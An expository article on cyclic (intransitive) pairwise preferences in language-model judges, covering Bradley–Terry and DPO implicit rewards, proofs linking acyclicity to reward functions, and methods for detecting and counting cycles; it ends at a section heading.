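# Cycles in the pairwise preferences of language models

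## What it means for a model to prefer one response to another

A large language model can judge text by picking the better of two responses to a prompt. Repeating this over many pairs gives a set of pairwise preferences, which can contradict each other. For example, a model may prefer response A to B and B to C, but also C to A, so no ranking of the three agrees with all of its choices. If we draw an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beats, the arrows form a cycle.

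*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) notes that model judges rank outputs, fill public leaderboards and help to train new models. Their contradictions therefore have some practical importance. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists them among the known inconsistencies of such judges, along with verdicts that change when someone repeats the question and a tendency to favour the response in one position in the prompt.

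Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) argued in *ContraSolver* that a model perfectly aligned with what people want from it should have no cycles among its preferences. They reasoned that the usual methods of training on preferences assume a hidden reward function, and that such a function puts the responses to a prompt in a strict order from best to worst. They also proposed an algorithm for removing cycles. The meaning of their claim about alignment depends on what counts as a model's preference, which depends first on how researchers ask for it.

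### Asking for a verdict

The usual way to find out which response a model prefers is to ask it a multiple-choice question. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge its own responses. They told it to act as a "helpful, respectful and honest rater", for instance of dialogue safety or of summaries, then gave it the question and two responses, labeled (A) and (B), and asked which was better. The prompt ended with "The proposed answer is: (", so the natural continuation was one of the two letters.

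A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that might come next. The experimenter can therefore read off the probabilities of the two letters without having the model write an answer. Suppose the first letter gets 0.72 and the second 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.90 for the first option and 0.10 for the second.

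Many judges show position bias, which means they favour a response for its place in the prompt. The experimenter therefore asks twice, swapping the two responses the second time, and averages the results. If a response gets 0.90 when it comes first and 0.74 when it comes second, the average is 0.82. This average is the verdict, the probability that the judge picks that response over the other. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses this method with a small model fine-tuned as a judge.

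Zhang and colleagues used the "average logit". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between the logits of the two letters equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the first letter after the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Averaging the readings above as log-odds gives a probability of about 0.835 instead of 0.82. The two methods can give different strengths of preference, but they always favour the same response. If a response gets p in one order and q in the other, both averages favour it exactly when p + q is greater than 1.

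It matters whether an experimenter swaps the positions of the two texts or only the letters attached to them. Zhang and colleagues' phrase, a swap of the "label-content mapping", could describe either. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) measured the effects of label and position separately. Its judge favoured the answer labelled A by 0.13 to 0.23 in log-odds, and the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48. A bias of 0.48 is enough to raise the probability of choosing the first answer from 0.5 to 0.62. Switching only the letters would have left the position effect, the larger of the two, in place.

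The same work did not use token probabilities, because training after the initial phase can leave a chat model's probabilities badly calibrated, so that they no longer match the frequencies they are supposed to express. It instead sampled the judge repeatedly and based the verdicts on its choices. This requires more queries, and the scale is coarse when there are few repetitions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) queried each pair three times, which allows only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Some experimenters also let the judge declare a tie. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) added each outcome's probability across both orders and chose the win, loss or tie with the largest total.

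A model's verdict depends partly on how the question is worded. When Yagubyan gave two OpenAI judges a second prompt template with the same meaning as the first, the majority outcome changed in 25% of the cases tested. The test covered only ten questions, so the figure is rough.

### From verdicts to a graph

Zhang and colleagues built a preference graph for each prompt, with a node for each response. They drew an arrow from one response to another exactly when the probability of preferring the first was above 0.5, and used that probability as the arrow's weight. Only the weight distinguishes a preference with probability 0.51 from one with probability 0.99.

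The table below gives an invented example with five responses, A to E, to a single prompt. These letters name the responses and are unrelated to the option letters in a judge's prompt.

| Preferred response | Beaten response | Probability of this preference |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.82 |
| A | C | 0.70 |
| D | A | 0.55 |
| A | E | 0.90 |
| B | C | 0.75 |
| B | D | 0.65 |
| B | E | 0.85 |
| C | D | 0.60 |
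| C | E | 0.72 |
| D | E | 0.78 |

A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five responses have ten. Every pair in the table has exactly one arrow. Graph theorists call such a graph a tournament, after a round-robin competition in which each player meets every other player once and there are no draws.

A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to its start. Responses A, B and D form one: A beats B (0.82), B beats D (0.65), and D beats A (0.55). A ranking consistent with the first two results would place A above D, which contradicts the third. The third preference is weak, since 0.55 is close to a coin toss, but the rule for drawing arrows does not take the strength of a preference into account.

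A graph with no cycles is acyclic. An acyclic tournament gives a strict order, which ranks all the responses from best to worst without ties. If comparisons are missing, an acyclic graph may give only a partial order, in which some pairs may be unordered. For example, if the judge compared only A with B and C with D, the graph has no cycle, but it doesn't determine whether A is better than C. In a partial order, if one response is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is still above the third.

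Zhang and colleagues variously call the order they assume "strict", "complete" and "partial". The difference does not matter for a tournament, because no pair is left out, but their own graphs could have gaps. They acknowledge that they do not handle ties, and they dropped arrows with a weight below 0.51 before choosing training data. Ties also allow a contradiction that is not a cycle of arrows. A judge can find A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C, which Wang and colleagues count as a violation.

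### Reward functions and training on preferences

The order in the ContraSolver argument comes from a reward function, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. In the setting that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, researchers see only which of two responses a person chose, not this number. They assume that the choices depend on a hidden reward function.

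The Bradley–Terry model connects the hidden numbers to the visible choices. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Conversely, a verdict of 0.82, like that for A over B in the table, corresponds to a lead of about 1.52 points. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the results.

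Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both ideas. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of responses and train a separate reward model on them, usually to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from a reference model, normally the version it started from. RLHF was behind the success of ChatGPT, and it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

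DPO, direct preference optimisation, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about the objective of RLHF: for any reward function r, the best language model π gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one takes the difference of two rewards. That leaves a Bradley–Terry formula containing only probabilities that the two language models can supply, and developers can train on human choices directly. The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward: it measures how much more likely a response has become relative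 to the reference model.

### Verdicts, scores and likelihoods

A model's preference between two responses can mean its verdict on the pair, the score it gives each response separately, or how likely it is to write each one. Only the verdict involves both responses at once, and it may not agree with the other two measures.

A model's scores often conflict with its direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, Wang and colleagues found a conflict between the scores on a five-point scale and the direct comparison in 23.32% of pairs. This count includes pairs that received equal scores but had a clear winner in the direct comparison. Yagubyan had two judges compare 29 pairs of good responses fifty times each and also score every response fifty times. The mean gap in score within a pair was 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet GPT-4o-mini returned the same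 verdict in all fifty trials on eight of the pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten.

Yagubyan suspects that a forced choice can exaggerate differences that are weak or absent. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicts to the scale, which gives responses of different quality the same score. The second explanation has some support. Yagubyan's responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which leaves little room for higher scores, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that scores for single responses cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. When Wang and colleagues had the judge use a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, conflicts fell by just over a third, to 14.89%, so coarse scales probably explain only some of the conflicts.

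Likelihood differs even more from judged quality. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long responses at a disadvantage however good they are. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) notes that strings that are simply more frequent get higher probability in more contexts. *RankAlign* (2025) treats the mismatch between likelihood and judgment as a "generator–validator gap" and measures it by correlating a model's log-odds of producing an answer with its log-odds of approving that answer when asked.

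In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models trained by RLHF or DPO assigned a higher likelihood to the response people preferred than to the one they rejected. On one dataset, four small open models did so in only 40% to 42% of pairs, and in 53% or 54% after a correction for length. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study compared their likelihoods with human choices, not with the models' own verdicts. Even so, the result makes it hard to infer a model's preference from how likely it is to write each response.

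The implicit reward of DPO is a score, although it is computed from likelihoods. Suppose training doubles the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.002 and leaves another at 0.01. The first now has the higher implicit reward, but the model is five times as likely to write the second.

Zhang and colleagues start from the reward function that DPO assumes and describe the language model itself as such a function. But they build the graphs in their experiments from the model's answers to a multiple-choice question. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward for every response it could write, but the definition of that reward does not prevent the same model from choosing A over B, B over D and D over A when asked about pairs.

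## Why preferences that follow a reward function cannot form a cycle

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a hidden reward function determines which responses a model prefers. If it does, the preferences cannot form a cycle. The proof requires each response to have the same reward in every comparison, which may not hold for a judge that reads two responses together.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward function as "capturing" a set of preferences if, in every pair, a response preferred with probability above 0.5 has the higher reward. The strength of the preference does not matter, as with the arrows of a preference graph. This condition is weak, and the Bradley–Terry model is one special case of it. The paper studies the majority preferences of groups of people, but its proofs about reward functions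 use only one probability per pair, so they also apply to a judge's verdicts.

### Why a cycle is impossible

Suppose a reward function r captures preferences in which A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. Then r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(D) and r(D) > r(A). Together, these give r(A) > r(A), which is impossible. A longer cycle leads to the same contradiction, because its chain of inequalities also returns to the response where it began. The proof does not need the Bradley–Terry formula, and it works even if the judge never compared some of the pairs.

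One can also add up the leads around the cycle:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(D)] + [r(D) − r(A)] = 0.

The three leads always sum to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. In a cycle, all three leads would be positive, so their sum could not be zero.

Both arguments concern choice probabilities, not single choices. If three responses have equal rewards, a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses between any two of them by a fair coin toss. Three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of these are cycles. So even though the judge's preferences follow a reward function, it will produce a cycle a quarter of the time if asked only once about each pair.

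### Building a reward function from a ranking

Liu and colleagues also proved the converse. If the judge has compared every pair without ties and the preference graph has no cycles, then some reward function matches all the preferences in the graph.

The first step shows that any tournament, with or without cycles, contains a path that visits every response once, where each response beats the next. One can build this path by adding responses one at a time. Each new response goes immediately before the first response on the path that it beats, or at the end if it beats none of them. Every response before it on the path beats it, so each response still beats the next.

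The second step uses the absence of cycles. If a later response on the path beat an earlier one, that preference and the stretch of path from the earlier response to the later one would form a cycle. In an acyclic tournament, therefore, every response beats all those after it, so the path is a strict order. Giving the last response a reward of 1, the one before it 2, and so on up to n produces a reward function that matches every preference.

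The invented responses A to E illustrate both steps. Starting with A and B and adding the others in alphabetical order gives the path D, A, B, C, E. But B beats D, so the arrow from B to D points backwards along the path and closes the cycle D, A, B. If we reverse the weak verdict for D over A, the same procedure gives A, B, C, D, E. Every arrow now points forwards, and rewards of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, match all ten verdicts.

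Any other rewards in the same order would fit the verdicts equally well. One example is each response's number of wins, which here is 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The theorem therefore shows only that one number per response can summarise an acyclic judge's verdicts on these five responses. The judge might not calculate anything like a reward, and the theorem does not predict how it would treat a sixth response.

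If the preferences contain no cycle, some reward function still fits them even when comparisons are missing, but the proof is different. Every acyclic graph contains at least one unbeaten response. Otherwise, we could move from any response to one that beats it and repeat this forever. Because the set is finite, we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, which would form a cycle. We can therefore give an unbeaten response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the remaining responses, giving each a lower reward than the last. The resulting order is partly arbitrary, since the graph may leave some pairs unordered.

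### Long cycles and cyclic triples

In a tournament, any cycle of four or more responses implies a cyclic triple. If A, B and C are consecutive responses on the cycle, then A beats B and B beats C. A and C must also have an arrow between them. If C beats A, the three form a cyclic triple. If A beats C, we can skip B and get a cycle with one fewer response. We can repeat this until we find a cyclic triple or the cycle has only three responses, which makes it a cyclic triple itself. Liu and colleagues give essentially the same proof, starting from the shortest cycle in the graph.

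The example contains the four-response cycle A, B, C, D. Since A beats C, we can skip B, and A, C and D form a cyclic triple. An experimenter with a full set of verdicts and no ties can therefore rule out all cycles by checking only the triples.

This shortcut fails when comparisons are missing. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The graph has a cycle but no cyclic triple, because any three of the four responses include a pair that was never compared. Comparing either missing pair would create a cyclic triple. For example, if A beats C, the triple is A, C and D, and if C beats A, it is A, B and C.

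Ties have the same effect as missing comparisons, because a verdict of exactly 0.5 produces no arrow. Elsewhere in their proofs, Liu and colleagues use an example in which four people rank four responses as ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Three of the four people prefer A to B, and three also prefer B to C, C to D, and D to A. But they split evenly over A and C, and over B and D, so the majority preferences contain a cycle of four and no cyclic triple. The claim that every cycle implies a cyclic triple therefore depends on the assumption that there are no ties, which Liu and colleagues make for their main theorem but do not repeat for this claim.

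### Ties

A reward function may give two responses the same reward, so the strict order that Zhang and colleagues assume requires all the rewards to be different. Rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 produce a ranking with a tie in the middle. This ranking is still acyclic, since the proof above used only strict inequalities.

How often ties arise depends on how the judge is asked. Liu and colleagues point out that an odd number of people choosing between two options cannot tie, and neither can an odd number of samples from a judge that must pick a winner. However, averaging the verdicts over both orders of the responses can create ties, because a judge that always chooses the first response then averages exactly 0.5.

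Ties can make preferences incompatible with every reward function, even without a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose A beats B, B ties with C, and C ties with A. If a tie means equal rewards, then r(B) = r(C) and r(C) = r(A), so r(A) = r(B). But A beats B, which requires r(A) > r(B).

If a judge prefers A to B but ties C with both, its verdicts are contradictory only if a tie means equal rewards. The definition used by Liu and colleagues places no condition on tied pairs, so rewards of 2.0 for A, 1.4 for C and 0.8 for B satisfy it. A judge could produce all three verdicts from these rewards if it declared a tie whenever two responses were less than one point apart, because A and B differ by 1.2 points and C is only 0.6 from each. Inconsistent ties may therefore show only that the judge cannot detect small differences, whereas a cycle of arrows in the verdict probabilities rules out a reward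 function whether or not a tie means equal rewards.

### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

The theorem concerns only which response wins each comparison. The Bradley–Terry model also determines by how much, and this makes it much more demanding. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, discuss the same formula in the Elo system, which rates chess players. It assumes that log-odds add up. If p(A, B) is the probability that A beats B, then

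log-odds of p(A, C) = log-odds of p(A, B) + log-odds of p(B, C).

Each log-odds is a difference of rewards, and r(A) − r(C) is the sum of r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C). The log-odds of preferring A to C are therefore the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. Equivalently, the odds of preferring A to C are the product of the other two odds.

In the example, A beats B with probability 0.82, or odds of about 4.56 to 1, and B beats C with probability 0.75, or 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model then implies odds of about 13.7 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.93, but the judge's probability is 0.70. The three preferences are consistent with the order A, B, C, which rewards of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce, but no choice of rewards gives all three probabilities in this model.

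Strong stochastic transitivity is a stronger condition than acyclicity but a weaker one than the Bradley–Terry model. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition because A's reward lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Neither of those leads is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either, and a larger lead gives a higher probability.

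| Responses, in order | First over second | Second over third | First over third: verdict | First over third: Bradley–Terry | Free of cycles? | Strong stochastic transitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 | Yes | No |
| A, B, D | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.89 | No | No |
| B, C, E | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |

For B, C and E, the verdict of 0.85 satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and misses the Bradley–Terry prediction by only a few points. The violation for A, B and C is more serious because it rules out any formula in which the probability of winning rises with the difference in reward, not just the logistic one. The cycle of A, B and D is an extreme case of the same problem, in which the verdict is on the wrong side of one half.

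Because the model is so restrictive, fitting it to acyclic preferences can rank the options in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues give an example with three players. The first beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second beats the third almost every time. Suppose these probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99. The order first, second, third agrees with every comparison. But when all pairs count equally, the fit ranks players by their expected total wins, which is 1.02 for the first player and 1.48 for the second. It therefore rates the second player highest and predicts that the first would beat the second only about a third of the time. Developers usually fit reward models for RLHF with the same formula, so a reward model could make the same kind of mistake.

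*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a result from game theory to split the log-odds for each pair of responses into a difference of rewards and a "cyclic" part that rewards cannot explain. The cyclic part averages to zero for each response.

For A, B and D, the log-odds around the cycle are 1.52 for A over B, 0.62 for B over D and 0.20 for D over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model they would add up to zero, but they add up to 2.34. Dividing this excess equally gives a cyclic part of 0.78 for each step. Subtracting 0.78 from each log-odds leaves 0.74, −0.16 and −0.58, which add up to zero and correspond to rewards of 0.44 for A, −0.14 for D and −0.30 for B. These rewards rank D above B, although B beats D in the direct comparison.

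The cyclic part measures how far the verdicts are from the Bradley–Terry model. Despite its name, it can be nonzero without a cycle, as it is for A, B and C, where the same calculation gives 0.59 per step. The preferences form a cycle only when the cyclic part is larger than any difference in reward that opposes it.

### Implicit rewards and separate scores

The implicit reward of DPO is a case where the theorem applies exactly. The formula for it comes from the solution to the RLHF objective, which is easy to check. For a given prompt x, RLHF looks for the language model π that maximises

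Σ π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The first term in the brackets is the reward, and the second is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Write π* for the known solution, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). If we solve this for r and put the result into the objective, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

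β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π*(y | x)).

The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are the same. The first term does not depend on π, so the best choice is π = π*. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, this derivation requires no assumptions about the reward function r.

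We can also run the argument in reverse, starting from any language model π, trained well or badly, and its implicit reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

With this reward, π_ref · exp(r̂ / β) equals π. The probabilities in π sum to one, so Z(x) = 1 and the optimal model is π itself. Every language model is therefore the optimal solution to the RLHF problem for its own implicit reward. This follows from the definition of the implicit reward and does not show whether that reward is a good one.

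The implicit reward assigns one number to each response, so the ranking it produces can have ties but no cycles. Suppose a reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.010, 0.004 and 0.001, and training changes these to 0.005, 0.004 and 0.003. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are about −0.07, 0 and 0.11. The third response ranks first, and the ranking has no cycle even if that response is the most harmful of the three. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. These functions include ones that rank responses in the reverse of the order people want.

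The same reasoning applies to likelihoods, even where they rank the responses differently from the implicit rewards, and to scores that a judge gives to single responses. Coarse scores produce many ties, but these ties are always consistent with each other. Cycles are ruled out only if each score is fixed before the comparisons. If the judge rescores A for each comparison and gives it 8 points against B but 6 against D, a cycle becomes possible because A no longer has a single score.

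### Verdicts that depend on both responses

A cycle can also appear when a formula uses two numbers for each response instead of one. Bertrand and colleagues describe such a formula, which they call a disc game. If response i has the numbers uᵢ and vᵢ, the log-odds that i beats j are uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. The two numbers can be treated as coordinates on a plane. If three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, the log-odds that each beats the next are the sine of 120 degrees, about 0.87. Each then beats the next with probability 0.70, which forms a cycle that no fixed single number per response could produce, even though each response's two numbers stay fixed.

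The general preference model extends this idea to longer lists of numbers. Huang and colleagues, who build on this model, show that with two numbers per response, a cycle cannot exist alongside another response that beats all its members. The same holds for a response that loses to all of them. Two numbers per response therefore could not reproduce the arrows among A to E, where A, B and D form a cycle and E loses to everything. Adding an ordinary reward to the formula removes this limitation, because E can have a very low reward.

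Other preference models, such as PairRM, take the two responses together as a single input and predict which is better. Huang and colleagues note that these models can in theory express cycles, but need a separate calculation for each pair. A language model that answers a multiple-choice question about two responses works in the same way. It can give weight to accuracy when comparing A with B and to length when comparing B with D, so its choices need not agree with a common set of rewards.

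Zhang and colleagues describe the probabilities in their graphs as the output of a latent reward function, but such a function could not produce the cycles that the experiments found. The verdicts of a model trained with DPO are separate from its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula for DPO's reward, and its title refers to "internal reward models" in the plural. The theorem does not cover whether a model's verdicts ought to follow its implicit reward, which is a question about alignment.

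## How cycles are detected and counted

A judge's verdicts may not fit any reward function, so experimenters have to check each preference graph for cycles. One way is to repeatedly remove a response that no remaining response beats. Every response in a cycle loses to another in the same cycle, so this never removes part of a cycle. If it empties the graph, there were no cycles. Otherwise, each response left loses to another one left, so they contain a cycle. We can find it by starting at any of them and repeatedly moving to a remaining response that beats the current one, until a response repeats.

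With the invented responses A to E, the procedure stops without removing anything, because A loses to D and each of the others loses to A or B. Stepping back from A leads to D, then B, then A again, which is the cycle we already know.

A computer only has to count each response's losses and, whenever it removes a response, subtract one loss from each response that the removed one beat. It handles each arrow once, so the check is fast even for thousands of responses.

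Tournaments allow an even shorter test. Iida (2009), in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, points out that a tournament has no cycles exactly when the numbers of wins are 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1. In a strict order, the best response beats all n − 1 others, the next beats n − 2, and so on. Conversely, if the wins follow this pattern, the response with n − 1 wins is unbeaten, and once we remove it, so is the response with n − 2 wins, so the removal procedure never gets stuck. A, B, C, D and E have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 wins, so there must be a cycle because A and B have the same number.

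### Collapsing cycles into tied groups

The removal procedure can leave responses that are not on any cycle, such as E in the example, which loses to everything but is left along with the other four. To find exactly which responses are on cycles, we need the graph's strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a set of responses in which we can get from any response to any other by following arrows, and which is not part of a larger set with this property. All the responses on a cycle belong to the same component. Any component with at least two responses contains a cycle, since we can follow the arrows from one response to another and back.

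To find A's component, we make one list of the responses we can reach from A by following the arrows and another of the responses from which we can reach A. The component consists of A and every response that appears on both lists. We can reach all the other responses from A. We can reach A from D directly and from B and C through D, but not from E. The components are therefore {A, B, C, D} and {E}. Repeating this search for every response would be slow in a large graph, but standard algorithms find all the components in one pass through the arrows.

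If we collapse each component into one tied group, the graph of groups has no cycles. If some groups formed a cycle, we could follow arrows from any response in one to any response in another and back, so those groups would have been a single component. In a tournament, every two groups have arrows between them, all pointing from one group to the other, so the groups form a strict order. In the example, the group of A, B, C and D ranks above E.

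*BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses tied groups to rank search results. In its experiments, a keyword search picks 100 documents for a query, and a language model then compares 10 or 20 of them at a time. Each comparison supplies an arrow for every pair of documents in it. The algorithm also places one document above another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second, so the model doesn't have to compare every pair. The algorithm stops once the arrows and paths determine how each of the current top ten documents relates to all the others.

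With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 43 queries, the 100 documents formed an average of 93.7 components when the model compared ten at a time, and 85.3 when it compared twenty. Most documents were therefore alone in their component. Components with more than one document averaged 3.7 and 6.0 documents, respectively. The keyword scores of the documents in these components varied about 40% less than those of neighbouring documents, which suggests that the cycles arose mainly among similar documents. The true components could be larger, because adding a comparison that the algorithm skipped can merge components but cannot split them.

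A component can be large even if the judge is almost perfectly consistent. Suppose 100 responses follow a strict order, except that the last beats the first. That one arrow closes a cycle through all 100, so they form a single component, and collapsing it discards the whole ranking. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, although they think it is rare with capable models.

### Counting cyclic triples

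The simplest statistic for a set of prompts is the share whose preference graph has at least one cycle, but it doesn't distinguish graphs with one cycle from graphs with hundreds. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, instead counted cyclic triples, which they called circular triads.

In a tournament, any three responses either form a cyclic triple or include one that beats the other two. A response with s wins beats both of the others in C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of responses that it beats. Adding these up over all the responses gives the number of triples that are not cyclic. There are C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples altogether, so the number of cyclic ones is

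T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s, 2).

In the example, this is 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 2, and the two cyclic triples are (A, B, D) and (A, C, D). The formula uses only the number of wins, so the cycles can be counted without checking each triple.

The sum in the formula is smallest, and T largest, when the wins are as equal as possible. This gives a maximum of (n³ − n)/24 cyclic triples if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency compares the actual number with this maximum:

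ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

The coefficient is 1 if there are no cyclic triples and 0 if there are as many as possible. Five responses can have at most five cyclic triples, and the example has two, so its coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The count can serve as a test of either the judge or the items. Iida explains that in sensory testing, experimenters assume that the items have an order and use the count to decide whether a person can judge them. Iida works on a decision-making method based on pairwise comparisons, where one assumes a competent judge and asks whether the items have an order at all. We can't tell from the number of cyclic triples which of these assumptions is wrong. The possible causes of cycles that Iida takes from Kendall and Babington Smith include differences too small for the judge to notice and a property that does not vary along a single line.

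All of these counts ignore the strength of the verdicts, which is a reason to use measures based on the probabilities as well.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) relates the coefficient to the Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise data into a part that a ranking can explain, a "curl" part from inconsistencies around triples, and a "harmonic" part from longer cycles that the triples do not account for. If the judge has compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero, and the curl is the same as the cyclic part of the log-odds that Huang and colleagues separate from the rewards. The paper describes the coefficient as a summary of the size of the curl, but the two are only loosely connected. If every arrow counts as 1, the values around a cyclic triple add up to 3 and those around any other triple add up to 1 (1 + 1 − 1), so a strict order has some curl even though its coefficient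 is 1.

### The fewest arrows to reverse

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, used a different count, the smallest number of verdicts that one must reverse to get a strict order. He remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only "reasons of simplicity and convenience" for counting triples.

In the example, reversing the arrow from D to A is enough. It is part of both cyclic triples and of the only cycle of length four, A, B, C, D. Reversing it leaves the order A, B, C, D, E. No other single reversal works, because the two triples share no other arrow. The solution is not always unique. If A, B and D were the only responses, reversing any one of the three arrows would work, but each would produce a different order. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) call all the orders that require the fewest reversals "nearest adjoining orders".

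Graph theorists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. A feedback arc set contains at least one arrow from every cycle, so deleting all its arrows leaves no cycles. Reversing them also works if the set is as small as possible.

The minimum number of arrows that must be reversed to remove all cycles can differ greatly from the number of cyclic triples. For example, if 100 responses are ranked so that each beats every response below it, except that the last beats the first, then the first and last form a cyclic triple with each of the 98 responses between them. Reversing the arrow between those two removes all 98 triples. The coefficient of consistency is 0.998, because 100 responses can form at most 41,650 cyclic triples.

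The minimum number of reversals is also much harder to compute. Counting the arrows that point backwards in a given order is easy, but there are 120 possible orders of five responses, 40,320 of eight and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of twenty. Good algorithms avoid trying most of them. The problem is still NP-hard, even for tournaments, so no known method is fast for every large graph, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

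The number of wins for each response is enough to count cyclic triples, but not to determine the fewest reversals that would produce a strict order. Suppose seven responses stand in a circle and each beats the next three. Each has three wins, there are 14 cyclic triples, and reversing six arrows produces a strict order. Now suppose each response instead beats those one, two and four places ahead. The wins and the number of cyclic triples stay the same, but every arrow is now in exactly two cyclic triples, so it takes at least seven reversals to break all 14.

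Finding the fewest reversals exactly is practical for small sets. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar did this with integer programming for rankings of eight summarisation systems, then compared the results with a human ranking for coherence. The method agreed with the human ranking on one more pair of systems than ranking by wins did for one judge, and on one fewer for another. It made no difference for the other two judges.

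### What coin flips would produce

To interpret these counts, we need to know what a judge with no preferences would produce. If the judge decides every comparison by a fair coin toss, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average. A tournament of more than three responses is less likely than a single triple to be free of cycles. Five responses have ten pairs, and therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely tournaments. Only 120 of these are acyclic, one for each strict ordering of the five responses, so the chance of avoiding a cycle is 11.7%.

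| Responses | Triples | Average number of cyclic triples | Average coefficient of consistency | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 0.375 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.015% |

If each preference is decided by a coin flip, the coefficient averages 3/(n + 1) when n is odd and 3/(n + 2) when n is even. This average approaches zero only for large sets. With five responses it is 0.5, slightly below the example's 0.6. Of the 1,024 possible tournaments among five responses, 480 (47%) have two cyclic triples or fewer, so the example is no evidence that the judge is doing better than chance.

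A significance test makes the same comparison formally. According to critical values that Iida lists, a judge of eight responses passes the test at the 5% level with at most 7 cyclic triples out of 56. With five responses or fewer, even a perfect result is not enough, because coin flips avoid all cycles more than 5% of the time. Experimenters who use small sets of responses therefore have to combine the results for many prompts.

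### Why more responses mean more cycles

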